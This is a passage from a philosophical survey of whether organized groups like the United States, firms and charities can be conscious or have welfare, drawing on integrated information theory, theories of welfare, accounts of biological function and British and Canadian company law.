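This doesn't rule out consciousness in the antheads, because their insects have no thoughts about the mammoth and neurons could do the same work. It doesn't rule out yours either if tiny creatures replaced your neurons. But the United States depends on people who think about it. If nobody in it knew that the country existed, or if simple computers replaced everyone, it could not do the things that made it look conscious. Kammerer allows that people could belong to a conscious group without knowing it, provided that the group's organization didn't depend on their thinking about it.

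In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) answers that this concedes most of what he wanted. He chose the United States as the most plausible example, but his main point was that some actual or easily arranged group of people is probably conscious if materialism is true. Kammerer's rule might not even exclude the United States. Schwitzgebel means roughly all the residents together with their computers and other belongings. People who talk about "the United States" may be thinking of the government or the land instead, in which case the rule doesn't apply.

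Another objection concerns Leo, who manages video feeds from part of the Tonga Trench for a conscious group. On Monday he has never heard of the group, and on Tuesday he learns about it but carries on as usual. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but keeps going because he feels he owes it to the group. By Thursday he has recovered and no longer needs that motivation. On one reading of Kammerer's rule, the group stops seeing that part of the trench on Wednesday and starts again on Thursday, although the feeds and the group's behaviour never change. Kammerer could reply that Leo's job didn't require him to think about the group, since he did it on Monday without knowing the group existed. But if "require" is that strict, perhaps no job requires such thoughts, because something without consciousness could in principle do the same work, and the rule would then exclude nothing.

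Schwitzgebel also suspects that the rule is ad hoc. Kammerer defends it on grounds of simplicity, arguing that we shouldn't ascribe consciousness to something if other subjects' mental states already explain what it does. Moen makes a similar appeal to parsimony in arguing against group minds. Schwitzgebel replies that if lower-level explanations always take priority, our cells will explain our behaviour and our own consciousness will explain none of it. Kammerer could restrict the rule to explanations that cite mental states, which cells don't have, but Schwitzgebel sees no independent reason for that restriction. The group-level explanation is also often simpler. An army may have landed at a particular beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital, and explaining the landing through every soldier's motives would be far more complicated.

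### How integrated is an organization?

List uses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. It holds that a physical system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information. The measure of integration, called Φ (phi), can in principle be calculated for a company. List uses a simplified version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't accept the theory.

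A system of switches, each on or off, follows a rule that determines its next state from its present one. The switches are divided into two parts, A and B. EI(B→A) is the uncertainty about A's next state when A's present state is held fixed and B is set at random, averaged over A's possible present states. It is an entropy, measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If B makes no difference to A, EI(B→A) is zero. EI(A→B) is the same quantity in the other direction.

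To find Φ, we do this for every possible way of splitting the system in two. For each split, we add EI(A→B) and EI(B→A), then divide the sum by the number of switches in the smaller part. The split with the lowest result is the system's weakest point, and Φ is the sum for that split before dividing by the number of switches.

Suppose each of four switches flips itself, from on to off or from off to on. A's present state determines its next state, whatever B is doing. Both quantities are zero for every division, so Φ = 0.

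Now put the four switches in a ring, so that switch 2 copies switch 1, switch 3 copies 2, switch 4 copies 3, and switch 1 copies 4. There are three kinds of division:

| Division | EI(B→A) | EI(A→B) | Sum | Sum ÷ size of smaller part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One switch and the other three | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two neighbours and the other two | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Switches 1 and 3, and switches 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

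If A is switches 1 and 2, for example, then switch 2 copies a switch whose state we know, but switch 1 copies switch 4, which is random. This creates one bit of uncertainty, and the opposite direction adds another. This kind of division gives the lowest figure in the last column, so Φ = 2 bits.

If we rewire the switches again so that 1 and 2 copy each other, and 3 and 4 do the same, every switch still copies another, but neither pair affects the other and Φ falls to zero. A system can therefore be very active without being integrated as a whole, so Schwitzgebel's figure for the total traffic between Americans reveals little about their country's Φ.

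List thinks real organizations are a bit like the two pairs, because companies and states consist of units that depend more on what happens inside them than on one another. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, agrees that this is true of many groups, but not all. A football team can't move the ball up the pitch unless its players constantly respond to one another. Even in a company, decisions by the firm as a whole may combine information from every department.

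The part of an organization that most resembles a cortex is probably its board or assembly. List argues that if a random process replaced some of the directors, the rest would respond sensibly and the board would keep working in a fairly orderly way, which suggests a low Φ. Kramer doubts this, and points out that if a random process replaced one player in a tennis doubles pair, the other would have to cover the whole court. List's argument also has a gap, because coping well with a random colleague doesn't imply a low Φ. In the ring, switch 1 keeps copying perfectly when switch 4 is random, which is why switch 1's next state becomes uncertain. Similarly, directors who respond to a colleague's random remarks make their own behaviour more random. Φ would be low if they ignored the colleague.

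List's other reason, which develops Chalmers's suggestion, is that most of an organization's information processing happens inside people's heads, and the connections between people add only a moderate amount. Kramer's counterexamples are couples who rely on each other to remember things, and brainstorming sessions in which the useful ideas come from combining different people's suggestions. These show that interaction can matter a great deal for a particular task, but not that a couple is nearly as integrated as a brain. List expects an organization's Φ to be above zero but far below a rat's or a mouse's. Nobody has calculated it, and the exact calculation is probably unmanageable for anything so complex.

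Tononi also holds, in what is called the exclusion postulate, that when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. A person's brain presumably has a higher Φ than any group the person belongs to, so the group would feel nothing even if its own Φ were substantial. Schwitzgebel objects that a big enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, could in principle integrate more information than any voter's brain. At some point, one more postal vote would make every voter unconscious without changing how they behaved. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch support the postulate by saying that every experience is definite, with its own content and no more. Kramer accepts this but doesn't see why a group's experience couldn't be as definite as its members'.

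### How much weight can the theory bear?

The theory's main support comes from research on brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but apparently produces no consciousness, and its wiring seems to be much less integrated. When researchers stimulate a conscious person's cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is complex and spreads widely. In an unconscious person, the response stays local or is the same everywhere.

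Aaronson's main objection is that a system could have a very high Φ while doing nothing except mechanical calculation. List can accept this, because he assumes only that a high Φ is necessary for a high level of consciousness, not that it is sufficient. But his argument fails if consciousness doesn't depend on Φ at all.

In 2025 *Nature* published a test of integrated information theory against its rival, global workspace theory. Supporters of both helped design the test and committed to predictions in advance. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images, and the results challenged both theories. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronization within the back of the cortex, which the researchers didn't find. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which was mostly missing. The study didn't measure Φ,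 so it bears only indirectly on companies and countries. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in 2023 calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and others objected strongly to the label.

Global workspace theory is more favorable to group consciousness. According to this theory, a brain is conscious of information when a central exchange collects it from specialized parts and makes it available to the rest. A group could have such an exchange, and List accepts that it would then meet the theory's condition. A firm whose managers pool reports every morning and send the results to all departments might qualify more easily than a nation. But List suspects the theory may account only for awareness, since it doesn't explain why widely available information should feel like anything.

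If a group did have experiences, they might be very different from ours. Kramer expects them to come and go with the group's tasks, so that a company would feel nothing outside working hours. A platoon might see and hear, because its soldiers have to share what they see and hear, but it probably wouldn't have a sense of touch. Schwitzgebel doesn't claim to know what it feels like for a country to enforce an embargo. This uncertainty is a problem for hedonists, who need to know whether an experience is pleasant. Even if they accepted that the United States was conscious, they would have very little idea which policies gave it pleasure.

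## Can a group without feelings be better or worse off?

Many philosophers accept the consciousness requirement, on which something has welfare only if it has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness. They would conclude that if no group feels anything, no group has welfare. The requirement is about capacity because people in a dreamless sleep feel nothing but still have welfare. Lovett and Riedener argue against group welfare by combining this requirement with the premise that organizations feel nothing.

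Part of the requirement's appeal comes from thinking about philosophical zombies, creatures that behave and function exactly as we do but have no experience. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, describes a strong intuition that a zombie's life is never good or bad for the zombie. A company with beliefs and aims but no feelings looks like a zombie whose parts are loosely connected. But the intuition doesn't explain why welfare would require experience, and Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that we aren't justified in accepting the requirement without a compelling rationale. She calls insisting on it anyway "consciousist".

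Lovett and Riedener defend the requirement by saying that it follows from plausible theories of welfare. It follows from hedonism, if pleasures and pains are feelings, and from a theory they prefer, on which friendships, knowledge and projects improve your life only if you endorse having them, where endorsing something means feeling positively about it. Takahashi replies that most philosophers of welfare don't think experience is all that matters. They think, for example, that it's bad for you if your friends secretly despise you, even if you never find out. This counts against hedonism but less clearly against the endorsement theory, on which real friendship can be better for you than fake friendship as long as you endorse it. Takahashi also objects, fairly, that Lovett and Riedener never argue for the endorsement theory.

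### Do a group's desires do it any good?

Takahashi then argues that anyone who uses theories of welfare to determine what can have welfare should expect organized groups to qualify, because desire theories and most objective list theories seem to cover groups' aims and achievements. Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, had earlier explored which theories of welfare would allow groups to have it.

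Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, denies that corporations have welfare and thinks this sort of inference overlooks the difference between what makes a life go better and what makes something capable of having a better or worse life. Lee compares welfare to weight. An object's weight depends on its mass, but only objects under a gravitational force have weight, so something can have mass and weigh nothing. Similarly, satisfied desires might determine how well off you are, but only if you are conscious. A company that isn't conscious could then have satisfied desires without being better off.

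That view is consistent, though Lee doesn't favour it himself. The gravity analogy is a weak argument on its own, because we know why gravity matters to weight, whereas Lee treats the role of consciousness as a starting point. His evidence is that asking whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's sounds like nonsense, which suggests that we use "welfare" in a thinner sense for corporations than for people. That may be right, but people happily ask whether McDonald's is doing better than it was five years ago, and comparisons between very different subjects, such as you and your cat, are often odd. Lee's stronger point is that we can ask about any person how desirable it would be to be in their position. For a company without feelings, there seems to be nothing to imagine.

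A more damaging objection comes from inside the desire theory. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) thinks that if satisfied desires are good for us, some beings without consciousness could probably have welfare too. But he doubts that every kind of desire counts. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because it would be rude to take it. You do what you are most motivated to do, yet you seem to give something up. Following Wayne Sumner and Chris Heathwood, Mogensen explains this by distinguishing behavioural desires from attitudinal ones. A behavioural desire is whatever moves you to act. An attitudinal desire also involves finding the prospect appealing, as you do with eating the pizza but not with being polite. On this account, you benefit only from satisfying attitudinal desires, which Mogensen thinks involve positive emotion or something like it.

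The desires that List and Pettit ascribe to groups are behavioural. A supermarket chain closes branches to reach its profit target, but their account doesn't imply that it is keen on profit. If Mogensen is right, Takahashi has shown that groups have desires, but not that they have the kind that matters for welfare.

Could a group have the right sort of emotions without feeling anything? Mogensen thinks emotions can be unconscious. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, happy or angry faces appeared too briefly for participants to notice. The faces changed how much of a drink thirsty participants poured and drank, but not how participants said they felt. Mogensen also discusses Shelly Kagan's thought experiment about a civilization of robots that have no experience. A scientist catches a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs for its life. Kagan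 and Mogensen both think it would be wrong to cut it open. Kagan thinks this is because the robots have agency. Mogensen thinks it must be because they have emotions, since corporations also have agency and nobody reacts this way to breaking one up. He doesn't put much weight on the case, because it's hard to picture the mother pleading without also picturing her as feeling something.

If emotions can be unconscious, though, it is harder to say why a firm couldn't have any. Some philosophers treat emotions as clusters of judgments, motivations and behaviour. On that account, a firm that loses a lawsuit may show something a lot like fear if it spends the next year auditing every department, cancelling projects and treating harmless enquiries as threats. But many theories also tie emotion to tracking changes in one's body, such as a racing heart, and a firm has no body of that kind. Even on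 the first account, most firms probably pursue most of their targets without anything resembling enthusiasm, so Takahashi's argument would cover fewer groups, and fewer of their aims, than it first appears to.

### Feelings borrowed from members

Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, suggests another possible source of a group's emotions: the feelings its members have as part of their roles. When a university drops in the international rankings, a lecturer who doesn't personally care about rankings might still feel humiliated on the university's behalf. Collins attributes the humiliation to the university if the lecturer feels it within the remit of the job, because of the job, while doing the job, and from the university's point of view. The feeling occurs in the lecturer, but the concern for rankings that makes it humiliation belongs to the university. Most of what employees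 feel doesn't transfer this way. A lecturer's hunger, for example, can't be attributed to the university, because being hungry isn't part of the role.

An obvious worry is that this counts the same humiliation twice, once for the lecturer and once for the university. When a spokesperson makes a statement for a company, there is only one utterance, and only the spokesperson physically speaks. Collins agrees that there is only one feeling and one subject of experience. But she replies that humiliation is more than a feeling, and that the lecturer, considered as a private person, doesn't have all of it, so the complete emotion is the university's. She concludes that groups can have a few moral rights for their own sake, such as a right not to have others gratuitously cause them bad emotions, but she doubts that they have a right to vote.

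Collins argues about rights rather than welfare. If her account also worked for welfare, it would supply the emotion that Mogensen finds missing in corporations. But the lecturer, not the university, has the miserable afternoon. Collins would say that the lecturer suffers only as a part of the university. Yet a football fan who cares about a result only for the club's sake is still the one who is miserable when the club loses. It is also unclear how badly things are going for the university if one lecturer out of 3,000 feels humiliated, although Collins's definition requires only one.

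### Stuck at zero

Takahashi argues that even if hedonism is true and pleasure is strictly a feeling, the consciousness requirement follows only if we also assume that nothing has welfare unless its welfare can be positive or negative. Takahashi tests this assumption with a case called Depressed Daisy. Daisy was happy until a car accident left her unable to feel pleasure or pain or to want anything, though she is awake and can talk and understand people as before. If hedonism is true, nothing will ever again be good or bad for her.

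Takahashi argues that Daisy still has a welfare level, namely zero. She is worse off than she used to be, which requires her to have a level now as well as before. She also seems different from a chair, which has no level at all. And she is exactly as well off as Noah, whose every pleasure happens to come with an equal pain. So a subject can have welfare without being able to rise above or fall below zero, and Takahashi infers that the same might be true of groups.

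Lee agrees about subjects like Daisy. A photon always has an electric charge of zero, but it would be a mistake to say the number three does, since numbers aren't the kind of thing that has a charge. Lee describes a subject named Zero, who can only ever experience grey and never likes or dislikes it, and another named Happy, who can only ever experience one unchanging pleasure. Like Zero, Happy can't become better or worse off, but she obviously has welfare, so being stuck at one level can't be what disqualifies Zero from having it.

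But Lee uses these cases to defend the view that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject. Zero, Happy and Daisy are all conscious, and a hedonist can say that this is what separates Daisy from the chair. Daisy's case refutes the extra premise, but it gives us no reason to group a company with her rather than with the chair. A company that never felt anything also has no happier past to compare with its present.

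It matters whether a group has a welfare level of zero or no level at all. Lee points out that average welfare should include subjects at zero but leave out things that have no level. Suppose a town has 100 people, each with a welfare of 10, and they set up 100 clubs, which feel nothing and don't affect anyone's welfare. If each club is a subject at zero, the town's average falls from 10 to 5. Takahashi is willing to consider such implications, and suggests both that the gap between groups at zero and people above it might be a bad inequality and that we might have reason to transform groups so that they could fare well. It seems much more natural to say that a chess club has no level.

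Saying that a group's welfare is always zero would not vindicate ordinary talk about groups either, because it would mean that no war has ever been bad for a nation. Takahashi thinks a subject with zero welfare might still matter in other ways, for instance because we should keep our promises to it. That may be so, but keeping them would then matter for some reason other than its effect on the group's welfare.

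### Ian's interrupted life

Another argument for the consciousness requirement is that it explains why apples, chairs and bottles of milk have no welfare. Takahashi's weakened consciousness requirement explains this equally well. Under this rule, something has welfare only if it has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness or some part of it has welfare. This excludes chairs, which have no parts with welfare, but not firms, whose employees have welfare.

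To show that the original requirement is too strong, Takahashi describes Ian, who loses the capacity for consciousness in a car accident at the age of five. He recovers after thirty years and enjoys five healthy years before another accident leaves him in a vegetative state for thirty more. He recovers again, lives well for five years and dies at 75. This was surely an unfortunate life for him, so he has a lifetime welfare. But he had the capacity for consciousness for only 15 years. Takahashi thinks that Ian, considered as someone who lasted 75 years, either lacks the capacity or is a borderline case. If so, Ian has welfare because some periods of his life do. And if a whole can be a welfare subject because of its parts in time, perhaps it can also be one because of its parts in space, such as a group's members.

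A defender of the original requirement can require only that the subject itself be capable of consciousness at some time. Ian meets this requirement and, assuming no group is ever conscious, no company does. Takahashi objects that welfare at a moment and welfare over a lifetime are too closely related to have such different requirements. If having welfare today requires the capacity for consciousness today, then having lifetime welfare should require that capacity throughout life. But that doesn't follow. A life can contain grief because of one bad year, and if a lifetime's welfare comes from its good and bad periods, a life needs only some such periods to have welfare.

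The step from time to space is even weaker. If Ian has a toothache at the age of four, Ian himself has a toothache, but a firm doesn't have a toothache when its accountant does. Perdurantists, who hold that people are made up of temporal parts much as a road is made up of stretches, can draw the same distinction, even though Takahashi's argument fits best with their view. On that view, Ian hurts at four because his four-year-old part hurts, but no similar rule connects firms and accountants.

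Takahashi also argues that Ian's first five years are a welfare subject in their own right. Ian had an identical twin, Ivan, whose life was just like his until the accident killed him. Ivan plainly had welfare, and Ian's first five years are intrinsically no different from Ivan. The argument has the awkward implication that each of us contains countless overlapping welfare subjects, including one that exists only during a root canal and so has the pain without the benefit. Mark Johnston calls such things personites and considers them a serious problem for practical reasoning.

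Takahashi grants that time and space often differ. A house that is never robust isn't a robust house, but one robust wall doesn't make the whole house robust. Takahashi replies that the analogy only loosens a necessary condition. If something has welfare only if it meets condition A, then it has welfare only if it meets A or B. This is correct, but the weaker condition would be true even if the original were true and no group had any welfare. It therefore leaves group welfare possible without supporting it.

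Takahashi challenges critics to find a requirement that excludes the obvious cases, keeps Ian, excludes all groups and is more plausible than the weakened version. Requiring consciousness at some time meets the first three conditions. Whether it is also more plausible depends on how odd one finds it that a thing could have welfare only because other things, which make it up, can feel.

### Ecosystems, and the Pope and a goat

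The weakened requirement also seems too permissive, since a forest containing rabbits meets it. Takahashi isn't worried by this, because the requirement is only a necessary condition for having welfare, and whether ecosystems have welfare is controversial anyway. A harder case comes from the metaphysical view that any objects together make up a further object. On that view, two strangers and a goat compose a single thing, and all three of its parts have welfare. Takahashi accepts that we would need some restriction on which parts count, and assumes that someone can find one.

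A desire theorist doesn't need it, because the Pope, the dentist and the goat have no desires as a trio. The hedonist fallback is harder to defend without it. A firm can't feel, want or enjoy anything that matters to its welfare. If it still has a welfare of zero, unlike a chair, only because its members have welfare, then the trio has a welfare of zero too.

Lee also complains that rules of the form "either this or that" are unsatisfying unless something explains what the two options have in common. Takahashi suggests that both involve having the capacity for consciousness within oneself. An apple is red because its skin is red, and a group might similarly count as a welfare subject because of its members. But an apple changes colour when its skin does, so if a firm got its welfare the same way, it would do well whenever its members did. That is not what Takahashi believes about the firm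 that raises pay. The analogy would have to explain why a firm has welfare at all without explaining how much it has, and it isn't clear that it can.

### Living up to its own story

On Patterson's perfectionist account, a group does well by autonomously realizing its narrative identity, which requires neither pleasure nor satisfied desires. A local newspaper, for example, might see itself as a check on the town council. If a new owner turns it into a betting guide, and profits and salaries rise, the newspaper is presumably worse off on this account, even though everyone who works there has gained. It would have done better to stay poor and expose a corrupt planning officer, provided it chose to do so itself.

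This fits groups rather well, since many organizations spend a lot of time deciding who they are. But they can also change their minds. If the newspaper's board decides that the paper was always really in the entertainment business, the betting guide counts as a great success. People redefine themselves too, but someone who persuades himself to enter the wrong career may still be miserable in it, and his misery is evidence that he chose badly. A group without feelings lacks that evidence. Patterson could answer that a story has to fit a group's history, or that the group must revise it autonomously, but a board can meet both conditions and still make it suspiciously easy for the paper to count as successful.

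The table shows what each theory implies for an organized group that has aims but no feelings. It sets aside Lee's view that only conscious things have welfare, which would make every answer "no".

| Theory of welfare | Can the group have welfare? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, with pleasure as a feeling | No, or at most a permanent zero | Whether the group belongs with Daisy or with the chair |
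| Hedonism, with pleasure as an attitude | Yes, if it can be pleased about something | Whether being pleased requires feeling |
| Simple desire theory | Yes | Whether the group really has desires |
| Desire theory limited to desires about oneself | Sometimes | Whether the group has aims for its own condition |
| Desire theory limited to desires with positive emotion | Probably not | Whether a group can have unfelt emotions, or borrow its members' |
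| Objective list that includes achievement | Yes | Whether achievement counts without enjoyment |
| Objective list that requires felt endorsement | No | Whether endorsement must be a feeling |
| Perfectionism about narrative identity | Yes | Whether the group acts autonomously and lives up to its story |

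## Do organizations have interests because they have functions?

Drought seems to be bad for a sugar maple, even though the tree has no feelings or desires. If drought is literally bad for it, then something can have a good of its own without feelings or desires, and perhaps organizations can too. Lovett and Riedener already grant that Goldman Sachs has "interests" in the sense that a plant does, which raises the question of what that sense is.

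Philosophers who defend the interests of plants distinguish between taking an interest in something, which requires a mind, and having an interest in it. A maple has an interest in sunlight simply because sunlight is good for it. The usual explanation of why sunlight is good for the maple and acid rain is bad for it is that the maple has ends of its own. Its leaves are for catching light, its roots are for drawing up water, and whatever helps them do this is good for the tree. The ends have to be the maple's own because if sunlight were good for it only because people like looking at maples, the good would be ours and not the tree's. This explanation still needs an account of what gives a leaf its function.

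### Two accounts of function

On the selected-effects account, a part's function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the part is there. Zebras have stripes partly because stripes kept biting flies off their ancestors, which helped those ancestors leave more offspring than stripeless zebras. Deterring flies is therefore a function of the stripes. The sound of a heartbeat is only a side effect, because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

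Organizations and their departments rarely reproduce, but Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, argues that a thing can have a function without reproducing. It's enough that it lasts longer than others in its population because of what it does. Suppose a hospital's trustees review its departments every year and close the ones that treat patients badly. Treating patients is then the function of the departments that remain. A department that survives only because nobody has closed it yet has no function in this sense. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) describes a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Departments competing for one budget plausibly meet this condition, but a village's only school may not.

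Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, find this kind of explanation in classical sociology. Max Weber thought that bureaucratic government spread because it was technically superior to the alternatives, so he explained why bureaucracies exist by what they do. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa add that a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a function of this kind.

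On the self-maintenance account, a part's function depends on how the system works now. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno 2009) developed this account for living things. It defines a part's function as its contribution to maintaining the organization that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body sustains the heart. If a maple formed by chance tomorrow, its leaves would have functions on this account but not on the selected-effects account, which requires a history of selection.

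A hospital has similar loops. Operations bring in fees, and the fees pay for the surgeons, the cleaners and the office that sends out the bills. The two accounts often agree about a hospital, but not always:

| Part of the hospital | Function on the selected-effects account | Function on the self-maintenance account |
|---|---|---|
| Billing office | Bringing in money | Bringing in money |
| Free clinic that loses money, which the trustees keep because it treats the poor | Treating people who can't pay | None, unless it also attracts donors or staff |
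| Car park that the trustees keep for visitors, without noticing that its fees pay for a ward | Giving visitors somewhere to park | Paying for the ward |

The disagreement about the car park may not last. Once the trustees notice the fees and keep the car park because of them, bringing in money becomes one of its functions on Garson's account too. The disagreement about the clinic is deeper, and it affects what counts as good for the hospital as a whole. Suppose the hospital closes its clinic and emergency department and becomes a prosperous cosmetic surgery business. This may be very good for it on the self-maintenance account, even though it has given up most of its parts' functions on the selected-effects account.

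Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think the self-maintenance account has little relevance to sociology, because social bodies aren't bounded organisms and don't cease to exist when somebody tampers with their parts. A hospital can sell its pharmacy or merge with a rival, but this may be only a difference of degree, since people can live without a spleen. A bigger problem for the account is that a nurse whose hospital closes can find another job, whereas a heart dies with its body. The account works better if we take the hospital's parts to be posts and departments, which disappear when it closes.

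### The welfare of a hiring committee

In *How Group Lives Go Well*, John Beverley and Regina Hurley base their account of group welfare on function. They use Basic Formal Ontology, a set of general categories for organizing data that began in biology and medicine. It defines a function as something a thing is disposed to do because of a physical makeup that evolution or deliberate design produced. A university sets up a hiring committee to choose candidates, so choosing candidates is the committee's function, even if its members chat about other things and never produce a list. In this scheme, parts of organisms have functions but whole organisms, including people, do not, so a committee is in this respect more like a heart or a knife than a person.

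Beverley and Hurley give four reasons for thinking groups have functions. A group's function helps explain why the group exists. It provides a standard for judging the group. It separates what the group is for from its side effects, as when a literacy charity happens to make people more politically aware. And groups can malfunction, as the charity would if it handed out esoteric philosophy books without teaching anyone to read them.

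They also consider a literacy charity that turns into a money-laundering operation. Its present function doesn't seem to explain why it exists, since nobody founded it to launder money. They reply that there may be two successive groups, each with its own function. If there is only one group, they say, its old function still helps to explain its new one, because a charity provides good cover for money laundering.

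On their view, what a member does in a role has positive value to the extent that it realizes the group's function, and neutral value if the member doesn't try. The group's well-being at a given time depends on the values of all these activities, and its well-being over a longer period depends on its well-being at each time in that period. Their main example is Jessica, a women's rights activist who suffers for the cause and dies before it makes much progress. Later activists' success doesn't improve Jessica's life, but her efforts were good for the movement, which does well over time.

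The account doesn't cover harm done by members. A treasurer who embezzles the charity's funds seems to count the same as one who does nothing, because neither is trying to realize the charity's function. Adding negative values could fix that. A harder problem is that the account's four reasons also apply to can openers. People make can openers to open cans and judge them by how well they do it. A can opener's squeak is a side effect, and one with a blunt wheel malfunctions. These facts can't be enough to give a committee welfare unless they are also enough to give a can opener welfare.

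### The trouble with can openers

The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler, among others, have raised this problem about artifacts. If a maple has a good because selection gave its parts ends, then a can opener should have one too, since people selected its parts for what they do. Basl and Sandler accept this conclusion. They point out that people already talk this way, as when they say that water is bad for electronics. They also find it plausible that if humans died out, sitting in water would still be bad for the cast-iron pans left behind. They add that something can have a good of its own even if no one is obliged to take that good into account.

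Basl later used the same reasoning against biocentrism, the view that all living things have moral status. According to a review of his book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that biocentrists need the selection-based account because he can find no other basis for the welfare of organisms that feel nothing. But relying on it would commit them to giving moral status to many things that nobody wants to give it to.

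If having a function is enough to have interests, then groups can have welfare, but only in a weak sense. A merger could be bad for a bank only in the way that rust is bad for a pan. Most people who grieve over what a war did to their nation probably think it was harmed in a stronger sense.

Another reply is that only things that maintain themselves have interests, which would rule out can openers but not maples. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* defends an account of this kind, partly because it also covers organisms that scientists build from scratch, which have no history of natural selection. But a candle flame also maintains itself, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, and it seems implausible that blowing out a candle is bad for the flame. Mossio and colleagues add that the system must be differentiated, with different parts contributing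 in different ways. This may exclude the flame, and it favours hospitals, which have many different parts. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, instead defends an account based on selection history. He and Sandler accept that a flower formed by chance would have no good of its own, even if it were identical to a flower that had one.

A third reply is that a can opener's ends derive from those of the people who made it. In response, Basl and Sandler imagine a couple who use genetics and upbringing to produce a child who longs to be a musician. The parents' intentions explain the child's goal, but the goal is still the child's. Similarly, people bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as for the shepherd.

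These examples work because the child and the dog have a good that doesn't depend on anyone's plans for them. A sheepdog that refuses to herd can still have a good life, but it's much less clear that a can opener that can't open cans could be doing well in some other way. Organizations seem to fall between the two. A hospital depends on people's purposes for everything it does, but it can outlast its founders and take on purposes they never had. This raises the question of which purposes are the hospital's.

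### When the disease is gone

Suppose a charity sets out to eradicate a disease and succeeds. It still has £40 million, 200 staff, and teams who know how to reach remote villages. The founders' deed mentions only that disease, and donors gave money for the same purpose. Nobody owns the charity. The staff would like to keep their jobs, so the board starts looking for another disease. Would a new cause be better for the charity than closing?

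If the founders' purpose determines the charity's interests, the charity has done everything it was for, and closing does not harm it. On the self-maintenance account, closing is very bad for the charity, and it might have been better off if the disease had lingered. The selected-effects account gives a mixed answer. Over the years, the board kept the field teams because they reached villages, which they could continue to do for another disease, but it kept the laboratory because it could identify this disease. Beverley and Hurley's treatment of the money launderers leaves open whether a charity with a new cause would be the same group or a new one that had taken over the old one's money.

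Biology has similar conflicts. Pacific salmon die after spawning, so selection has shaped their bodies to do something ruinous for the individual fish. Perhaps the good of a salmon is also partly indeterminate. But a salmon has one evolutionary history, whereas the charity has founders, donors, staff and a board, each with a different idea of what it is for. Unless something makes one of these ideas the charity's own, "good for the charity" may have no single meaning. A desire theorist could appeal to whatever the charity now wants as a group, but the appeal to functions was meant to avoid relying on desires.

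### The interests of the company

Company law has to settle such conflicts, because directors need to know whom to serve. In Britain, *Companies Act 2006, Section 172*, requires a director to do what he believes, in good faith, is most likely to make the company succeed "for the benefit of its members as a whole". The members of an ordinary company are its shareholders. In doing so, the director must consider other matters, including the long term, employees' interests, relations with suppliers and customers, the community and the environment. The government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* call this principle "enlightened shareholder value".

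If a company has purposes other than benefiting its members, its directors must pursue those purposes instead. The notes give charitable companies as an example. So if the disease charity is a British company, its directors have a duty to serve its purposes, and under that duty its survival matters only as far as it helps achieve them. According to the notes, the directors decide in good faith what the purposes are.

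Canadian law puts more emphasis on the company itself. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). Investors wanted to buy BCE, the parent company of Bell Canada, for about 40 percent more than its market price, largely with borrowed money. Bell Canada would guarantee about $30 billion of the debt. Shareholders approved the deal with nearly 98 percent of the vote, but Bell Canada's bonds stood to lose about a fifth of their value, and bondholders sued. The court held that directors must act in the best interests of the corporation. These often coincide with the interests of shareholders and other stakeholders, but if they conflict, "the directors' duty is clear — it is to the corporation". When deciding what is best for the corporation, directors may consider shareholders, employees, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment, and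 no group automatically comes first. The bondholders lost because the directors had considered their position and had never promised to protect the bonds' market value.

The Supreme Court of Canada had allowed directors to weigh this wide range of interests in an earlier case, *Peoples v. Wise*. A commentary from the University of Toronto Faculty of Law objects that a duty owed to everyone is in effect owed to no one. Strictly, the court held that directors owe this duty only to the corporation. But the objection has some force, because it's hard to show that directors have failed a corporation if its interests can include almost anybody's.

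These rules show that lawyers find it useful to distinguish a company's interests from what its shareholders want at the moment. They don't show that anything is good or bad for a company in its own right. British and Canadian law might describe two firms' interests differently even if the firms' parts do exactly the same things. This difference alone wouldn't prove that the interests are a legal invention, because countries also differ over what is in a child's best interests, and children certainly have interests. But we have reasons outside the law to believe that children have interests.

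The treatment of insolvency makes the legal notion of a company's interests look more like a device for protecting people. In the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA* (2022), a company, AWA, had paid its only shareholder a dividend of €135 million and became insolvent almost ten years later. The court held that when a company is insolvent or close to it, its interests include those of its creditors as a whole, and that these become paramount once insolvent liquidation is inevitable. The directors still owe their duty to the company. AWA's directors hadn't breached it, because insolvency wasn't even probable when they paid the dividend. When a company's debts overtake its assets, its functions can stay the same even though different people's money is now at risk.

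Shareholders can also ratify some decisions that would otherwise breach the directors' duties, but not if the company is insolvent or the decision would make it so. If every shareholder of the overpaying firm approves the overpayments and the firm stays solvent, a British court may therefore find that nobody has wronged the firm. By contrast, nobody else can give up a maple's interest in water on the tree's behalf.

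## Why do many philosophers hold that only individuals count?

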